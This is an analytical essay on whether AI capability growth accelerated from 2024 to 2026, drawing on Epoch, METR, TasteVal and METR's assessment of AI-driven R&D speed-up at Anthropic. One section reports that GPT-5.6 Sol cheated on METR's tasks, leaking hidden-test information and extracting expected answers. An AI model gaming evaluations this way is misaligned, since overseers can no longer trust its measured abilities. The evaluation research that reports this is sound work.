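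The test's design also makes the estimated date earlier. Its two segments have to meet, so the line can bend but cannot jump. If the frontier jumped in September 2024, the best-fitting line would start climbing before then. Extending Epoch's separate line for reasoning models backwards shows the size of this effect, since it crosses the line for other models in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. A bend in April is therefore about what this method would produce if the only change had been a jump in September, followed by a steeper slope.

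There are too few records to tell how much each explanation contributes. The same kind of test on METR's data puts the break in October 2024, just after o1-preview, with growth 40% faster afterwards. It seems safest to treat the speed-up as spread over 2024, with better ordinary models contributing first and reasoning models adding a large step at the end.

### METR's doubling times

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR excluded a group of very short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of that rate. METR raised the possibility of a speed-up in 2024, but the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that only six data points supported it.

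METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) strengthened the case for a speedup. It expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The last column shows how many times the horizon multiplies each year, which is 2^(365/d) for a doubling time of d days.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
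| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The top row hardly changed because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. For models released from 2023 on, the 95% interval on the new tasks runs from 107 to 161 days, well below 196. METR gave no interval for the fit that starts in 2024.

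The trend is faster when the fit starts later, as it would be if progress had sped up, but METR's series includes the same flat period as the ECI. On the new tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 for the November 2023 version. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes two years later. The horizon doubled every 151 days measured from the March version and every 116 days measured from the November version, and the eight flat months account for the whole difference. A fit that begins in 2024 leaves those months out, so its doubling time of 89 days describes the pace since 2024 well but exaggerates how much faster that is than the pace of the preceding years.

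The choice of tasks also affects the measured speed of progress. With METR's new task set, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest.

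METR then found a mistake in its fitting procedure. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that a penalty on steep curves had made every model's estimated success rate fall too gently as tasks got longer. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated growth. The correction of 3 March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

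This affects the doubling time much less than it affects any single horizon. Later figures put Opus 4.5, the newest model in the January table, at 293 minutes instead of 320, a fall of about an eighth of a doubling. There are about seven doublings between early 2024 and Opus 4.5, so the doubling time would lengthen by only a day or two. A 20% cut to the newest horizon would raise the doubling time from 89 days to about 93, and halving that horizon would raise it to about 103.

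Other choices could have a larger effect on the level of the horizons. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR also estimates that errors in the task lengths may inflate the best models' horizons by something like 30%, though it cannot rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction. Most of these adjustments reduce recent horizons more than old ones, so they would make the speed-up somewhat smaller, but none comes close to raising the doubling time from 89 days back to 196.

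More basically, a doubling may not mean the same thing at every length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI changes with task length, rather than assuming that it rises at an even rate. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

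This matters for 2024 in particular because almost all of that year's progress took place in the easy stretch. On METR's old tasks, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 6 minutes that February, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of about 30. Nguyen and Fithian's other results nevertheless suggest that the speed-up was real. Their method also gives each system an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. Once rescaled, these scores nearly matched the horizons from the usual method, which assumes an even rise in difficulty. METR's chart thus appears to track ability well, even where its figures in minutes are off. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

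METR's data are of little use for judging progress over short periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the measurements are too noisy for trends shorter than several years. It notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better. That overlap is tiny in the METR figures that Epoch used (GPT-4's interval ends at 9.7 minutes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's starts at 9.5), but the essay's wider point is still right. *How to game the METR plot* adds that most of the progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. One of the lead researchers writes in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The data can support the claim that growth since 2024 has been faster than the long-run average, but they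 can't show in which quarter the growth rate changed.

### Mathematics and code

Epoch AI's three accelerating metrics lean towards programming and mathematics. They also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. FrontierMath, for instance, counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning too. Companies worked hardest on these subjects, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where answers are harder to check.

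WeirdML is the only metric on which Epoch found no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. It consists of programming tasks that a computer scores automatically, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the reason. Epoch suggests the reason is that a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, some of the speed-up on other metrics comes from models learning to work with tools and repeated attempts, and it would be smaller on tasks that restrict them.

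However, the WeirdML result is weak evidence, because Epoch has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, and a change in slope is hard to detect with such a short baseline. Epoch would like to run the same tests on subjects beyond programming and mathematics, but few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models.

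## Late 2025 to mid-2026: training on long tasks

In late 2025, developers began to release models that could work on one task for hours. Such a model works as an agent, taking an action on a computer, reading the result and choosing the next action until it judges the task finished. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December, and many people date the rise of useful agents to about then. This period counts as a new stage if developers had found another way to turn compute into capability, but as a continuation of the previous one if they were applying reasoning training to longer tasks.

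### What changed in the training

DeepSeek trained R1 by having it write a complete solution, which a program then scored. Agent training uses the same cycle of attempts, scores and updates, but each attempt takes place in an environment, a simulated computer with files, tools and a task. The model writes a command and the environment returns the output. This exchange may repeat hundreds of times before a program checks the result, for example by running a test suite.

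Longer attempts take more time to run and check, which is why DeepSeek did little of this training on software repairs. Building the environments is also still hard to automate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's internal figures. OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 29% of their attempts to create environments for training and evaluation.

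The gains come from greater reliability. As with multi-digit answers scored by exact match, an agent that gets each step right with probability p finishes n steps with probability pⁿ, so it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, as does noticing and repairing half of the mistakes. Real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows how steadily reducing small errors can produce exponential growth in time horizons.

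Long tasks can also produce more text than fits in a model's context window, the limited amount it can read at once. Developers first used compaction, in which the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its September 2026 flagship, explains that each compaction can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. Astra can instead keep notes that carry over from one window to the next, and can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

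People can also run many agents at once. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four running at the same time, and over a tenth had at least 16. Extra agents help most when a job splits into independent parts. If each round of experiments depends on the results of the last, extra agents can only run more experiments per round.

Base models were also growing again, starting with Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. As in 2024, the causes of the capability gains are hard to separate, because agent training, better memory and larger base models all arrived within about a year and no developer has published a comparison that varies only one of them.

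### METR's suite runs out of hard tasks

METR's time horizons were the most widely quoted evidence that agents had improved. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

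The rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could reflect horizons doubling every three months, although it looks like a break in the trend. At that rate, a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of nearly nine hours, well inside the interval around Opus 4.6's estimated horizon.

The estimates became so vague because the suite had too few hard tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Few of the tasks in METR's suite take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes about 30 hours. In May 2026, METR reported only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", and warned on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had guessed about 40 hours,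 longer than any task in the suite, by extrapolating from Anthropic's own capabilities index.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added a different problem in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

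| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last rows differ by about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. None of the three figures is robust. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that Sol could not have done the task honestly, but nobody knows whether that is true. Counting it as a success credits Sol with work it didn't do and removes most of the failures that show where its ability ends. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

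METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-run trend that Sol was not far beyond its rivals. That judgement is sensible, but because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's measured horizon, that horizon can't also serve as evidence about the trend.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new suite that METR released on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article relaying a report in The Information, Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. This is only a rough check because the two suites differ, but it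 gives no sign of a sharp change in pace.

The new results are much weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this if the gains came from reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

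### Cyber tasks and ARC-AGI-3

Hacking suits this kind of training because an attack either works or doesn't. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that the newest models were above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. AISI also estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, so its estimate of general progress looks similar to other groups' estimates, while progress on its cyber tasks looks faster.

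OpenAI's tests support this. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Models might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39% and Sol's to 5.5%, widening the gap between them from 21.5 to 33.5 percentage points. The drop suggests that familiarity had inflated the older scores, though the new set may also be harder. OpenAI reported these figures for its own models, tested with their safeguards switched off.

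Scores rose most sharply on ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules it has to discover by acting. The benchmark compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need, and people can solve every puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 had the best score at the time, 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles.

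The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised comes from a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context. The same model on the same day scored 37 points higher because of a change in the software around it. This is unusually direct evidence that memory management matters for long tasks. It is also a reason not to compare the 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.2%, as OpenAI encourages readers to do in its launch table.

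Even the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is weaker evidence of general progress than it seems, because benchmark scores follow an S-curve. If ARC-AGI-3 were as steep as the first ARC-AGI (a slope of 0.21), the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index would imply a gain of about 28 points in general ability, or two years of progress at 14 points a year. ARC-AGI-3 would need to be more than three times as steep for six months of normal progress to explain the rise. The formula fits ARC-AGI-3 loosely because the benchmark doesn't score puzzles as simply right or wrong, but models probably did improve much faster at exploring unfamiliar environments than at most other things.

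### Agents on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents succeeded at research tasks that OpenAI staff assigned. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula can convert these rates into rough horizons. If the two groups represent tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 10 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but the horizon is far shorter than a working week. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to about 16, because success rose faster on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The curve is fitted to only two points, so there is no other data to check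 it against, and the 80% figure lies well outside the range of the data.

The stagnation at 80% matches Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. In his view, benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to judge the results, while real work is messy.

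The real-work figures may understate progress because people give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, and OpenAI acknowledges that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks over the year. But the gap in level is too large for that alone to explain. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users, so a single time horizon describes their abilities poorly.

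### Judgement about experiments

Most of these tests measure both how well a model chooses a plan and how well it carries the plan out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated the choice of plan in AI research. It gave 20 models from 2023 to 2026 eight open-ended problems, such as selecting text for a pretraining run. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four experienced researchers worked under the same limits, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the expert baseline.

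Jaffe and Sherburn score the results in two ways. The performance multiplier compares final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert's solution gets 1. The compute multiplier compares the computing time needed to reach the same score. If the expert's solution needs 20 hours and the model's needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

The compute multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 (interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the best model now beats the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until GPT-5.2 was released on 11 December 2025, and every 3.0 months afterwards (interval 1.7 to 5.0). A statistical test strongly supports a break in the trend at that date. But the performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break (p = 0.12).

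Diminishing returns may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that late in a run, each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert ends at 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead ends at 1.1 and reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, so its multipliers are 1.1 for performance and 2 for compute. A model that is 0.2 ahead has multipliers of 1.2 and 4. On this flat part of the curve, each further gain of 0.1 in the final score therefore doubles the compute multiplier. Early in a run the curve is steeper, and the same gain in score saves less time.

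The bend in December 2025 could thus partly reflect models approaching expert level. Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with GPT-4's runs and Opus 5.0's as well as with the experts, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The compute multiplier is still the relevant number for estimating how far a fixed research budget will stretch. Together, the two measures are only half convincing as evidence that AI research judgement suddenly got better.

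Some details of the runs suggest that models became better at sustained work. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their solution after 30 hours of computing time, compared with 43% of those by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 tended to submit one workable solution and then adjust its settings. But unlike the best human researchers, models still rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small gain was luck. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 model submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this result may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

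TasteVal's tasks are easy to score, unlike much real research. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data. The compute multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Since both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, there is no sign that the growth rate would differ under these messier conditions.

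### Progress without written reasoning

Another way to find the source of the gains is to stop models from reasoning in writing. *Think Fast* (June 2026) made models released from 2019 to April 2026 answer immediately, and estimated the length of task they could do this way, measured by how long the tasks take humans. That time horizon doubled about once a year, far more slowly than METR's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with an interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The paper's median projection was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

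Through mid-2026, most of the growth in time horizons came from models writing out their reasoning, using tools and checking their own work. Reasoning training teaches models to write out their reasoning, and agent training extends this to using tools and checking work. Gains in what a model can do without these steps presumably come mostly from pretraining, though post-training can add to them.

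GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of the projection. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same research team, estimates that its time horizon without written reasoning was probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. On the central estimates, that is two to four doublings in about five months. Without written reasoning, Astra's accuracy across 37 benchmarks was on average 19.5 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's. Astra scored 92% on the first ARC-AGI, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, and 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39%.

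The size of the jump is uncertain because Astra was too capable for the tests to measure well, as Mythos had been for METR's. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks. A fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks alone put its horizon at 150 minutes, with no upper limit on the interval. The researchers thought this implausible, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

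When a reader asked what justified that assumption, the reply was that Astra does badly on some much shorter puzzles (15% on one kind of number grid), so it would surely fail longer versions. Varying the number and length of the imaginary tasks moved the median between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. According to the post, Astra's median is 2 to 3 minutes on the 16 benchmarks where its horizon can still be measured, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. That comparison is unfair to Astra because it drops the benchmarks where Astra did best, but it shows how much the estimate depends on benchmarks that can no longer measure its horizon. AISI's separate estimate, from mathematics alone, was 30 minutes.

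If the jump is real, it fits the renewed fall in OpenAI's pretraining losses better than it fits agent training. A model that thinks further ahead before writing anything can make better use of each step in a long task, so the two kinds of progress may add to each other.

### A new stage, or the reasoning stage continued

The growth rate of general capability did not visibly change in this period. On Epoch AI's index, the trend line for reasoning models rises about 14 points a year through June 2026, and the published scores give no reason to start a new line in late 2025. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a slightly faster rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

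Mythos was the best candidate for a break from the usual pace of progress. Outside analysts estimated its score on Epoch's scale at around 161, which Todd thinks is slightly too high. At the usual pace, scores would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 159 by April 2026. Based on Anthropic's own index, however, Todd thinks Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months.

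He suggests that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. A reader pointed out that the 161 was converted from Anthropic's data, so the two results are not independent. They may only show that Anthropic had been behind the industry's trend and caught up with it.

Todd considers four explanations for Mythos's capability gains: chance, an unusually large increase in model size, general skills for long tasks that build on themselves, and help from AI in Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. A larger model would produce a one-off jump, whereas general skills would raise the rate of progress, because an agent that can plan and correct itself over weeks might soon manage months. One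 of Todd's readers doubts this, since being able to handle tasks of several weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a project lasting years.

The data on public models can't settle whether the underlying rate of progress has changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, although he was always sceptical of that interpretation.

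On balance, late 2025 to mid-2026 looks like a continuation of the reasoning stage on longer tasks, with a possible one-off jump from larger base models in the spring. The learning method was the same, Epoch's index kept rising at the same rate, and the fastest gains came on tasks that a program can check. The strongest contrary evidence comes from TasteVal. When Jaffe and Sherburn plot its compute multiplier against Epoch's index of general ability instead of release dates, the break remains. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points afterwards. Models gained research judgement, or at least efficiency with experiments, much faster than the index would suggest.

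The trend may be different for the unreleased models that companies use internally. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

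## Autumn 2026: is AI speeding up its own development?

METR reached its figure of 1.9 by working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and whether the models themselves were the reason. If AI now does enough research to bring the next models sooner, late 2026 belongs to a new stage in which research done by AI drives the gains. AI R&D acceleration measures how many times faster progress runs than in an earlier period, whatever the cause. It is harder to determine how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

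### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data that AI companies normally keep private. According to thezvi, who quotes it at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

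The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler description of the speedup, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

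METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025. This baseline excludes the flat year after GPT-4, a year that made the 2024 speed-up look larger than it probably was. The doubling would therefore start from a pace that reasoning training had already raised. METR says it could still be overestimating, in part because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Much of the result depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card (the technical document published with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer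 unreleased models.

The 1.9 ratio also depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. If the whole field was also gaining about 15 points a year before October 2025, it has gained about 21 a year since. The other 8 of Anthropic's 29 points a year would then come from catching up with its rivals or pulling ahead of them.

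METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case some of the apparent speed-up comes from a starting point that is too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the Anthropic-only figure the better guide. A forecast of the best model from any developer should probably start from 1.4.

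METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, though the team had internal disagreements. METR had previously thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both had expected less acceleration than METR now estimates, which is some reason to think that METR didn't simply find what it was looking for.

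### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The benchmark ratio is therefore only the part of METR's case that it could publish, and METR says the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

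Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from testing the most important conclusion, the one about causes. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

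METR and Anthropic are fairly independent of each other. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. The review was also meant to cover how much of Anthropic's compute goes to safety work and how much to making models more capable, but Anthropic withdrew that part midway, when METR had not yet drawn a conclusion.

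### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. One reason is that METR is confident Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so something else must have sped up. Another is that interviews and staff surveys are consistent with AI use having doubled the pace.

To turn an 80% share into a number, it helps to treat the causes as factors that multiply. If the whole speed-up is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, then

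AI's factor = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

all other factors = 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15

and 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. On this reading, Anthropic without AI's help would be progressing about 1.15 times as fast as in the earlier period. If the causes add instead, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0 and the rest supplies 0.2, so Anthropic without AI would be at 1.2. The two versions hardly differ here, but they drift apart for larger speed-ups. The table shows AI's multiplying factor for other combinations, including a 50% share, which is about the least that "a majority" allows.

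| Overall speed-up | AI's factor at a 50% share | At an 80% share | At a 100% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 | 3 |

METR's range for the overall speed-up is wide enough that AI's contribution could be a factor of anywhere from about 1.1 to 3. If AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up on a log scale, the overall speed-up would have to reach 2^(1/0.8) ≈ 2.4 for AI alone to double the pace.

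Ruling out faster growth in compute is only weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because better ideas from people, more staff, or better use of the same compute could also explain it. For instance, the large linked racks of chips that Nvidia sold from 2025 let developers run much bigger models, even if their total compute grew no faster. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI's share would then have grown during 2026. If so, the 80% applies to October 2026 and not to the whole year that the 1.9 covers, and multiplying the two figures would wrongly treat them as describing the same period.

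### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's estimates rose over the autumn, though they don't all measure the same thing. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this public version with the private one that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

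In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration driven by AI. That month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. The Haiku 5.5 system card later gave a figure of 1.7, and METR then gave one of 1.9.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's August and September statements cover only the part of the speed-up that AI causes, whereas METR's factor of 2 covers every cause. With 80% of the speed-up attributed to AI, METR's central figure for AI alone is 1.74, which is also below 2. The main change between August and November was the number of new models in the data.

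The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy attaches obligations to acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further, saying that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

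Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries out the work while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude judges research would directly affect the index.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it could not alone account for METR's result. If Claude's part of the work took no human time and people spent the freed time on the remaining 74%, they would finish 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To reach a factor of 1.74, AI would also have to make people about 1.3 times as fast at the work they still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working on its own. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous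 contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

The index measures how much work Claude leads, but it doesn't weight each task by how much it contributes to the next model, so it may be rising fastest on the parts of research that matter least. Even if Claude leads a quarter of all tasks, those could include few of the decisions that determine whether a training run succeeds.

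### From faster researchers to faster research

Anthropic's researchers may be producing far more than they used to without the company's models improving at the same rate. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

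Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the figure nevertheless implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher achieves. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The logic is easiest to see for a researcher who originally spends half the day on code and half on everything else. In a standard economic model, output is the square root of code times other work:

output = √(code × other work)

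With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output is multiplied by √8 ≈ 2.8. If code were instead useless without a matching amount of other work, even instant coding would free only the half of the day spent on it, so the researcher could at most double both code and other work. A sensible researcher would then never produce eight times the code. Anthropic's staff do produce that much, which suggests that the extra code is useful by itself.

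The formula's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may simply write longer programs. A reader of Kwa's post also said that AI let their team write code to test more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before. If much of Anthropic's extra code is for testing ideas in this way, the gain per researcher is smaller than the formula implies.

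In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported about half that for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

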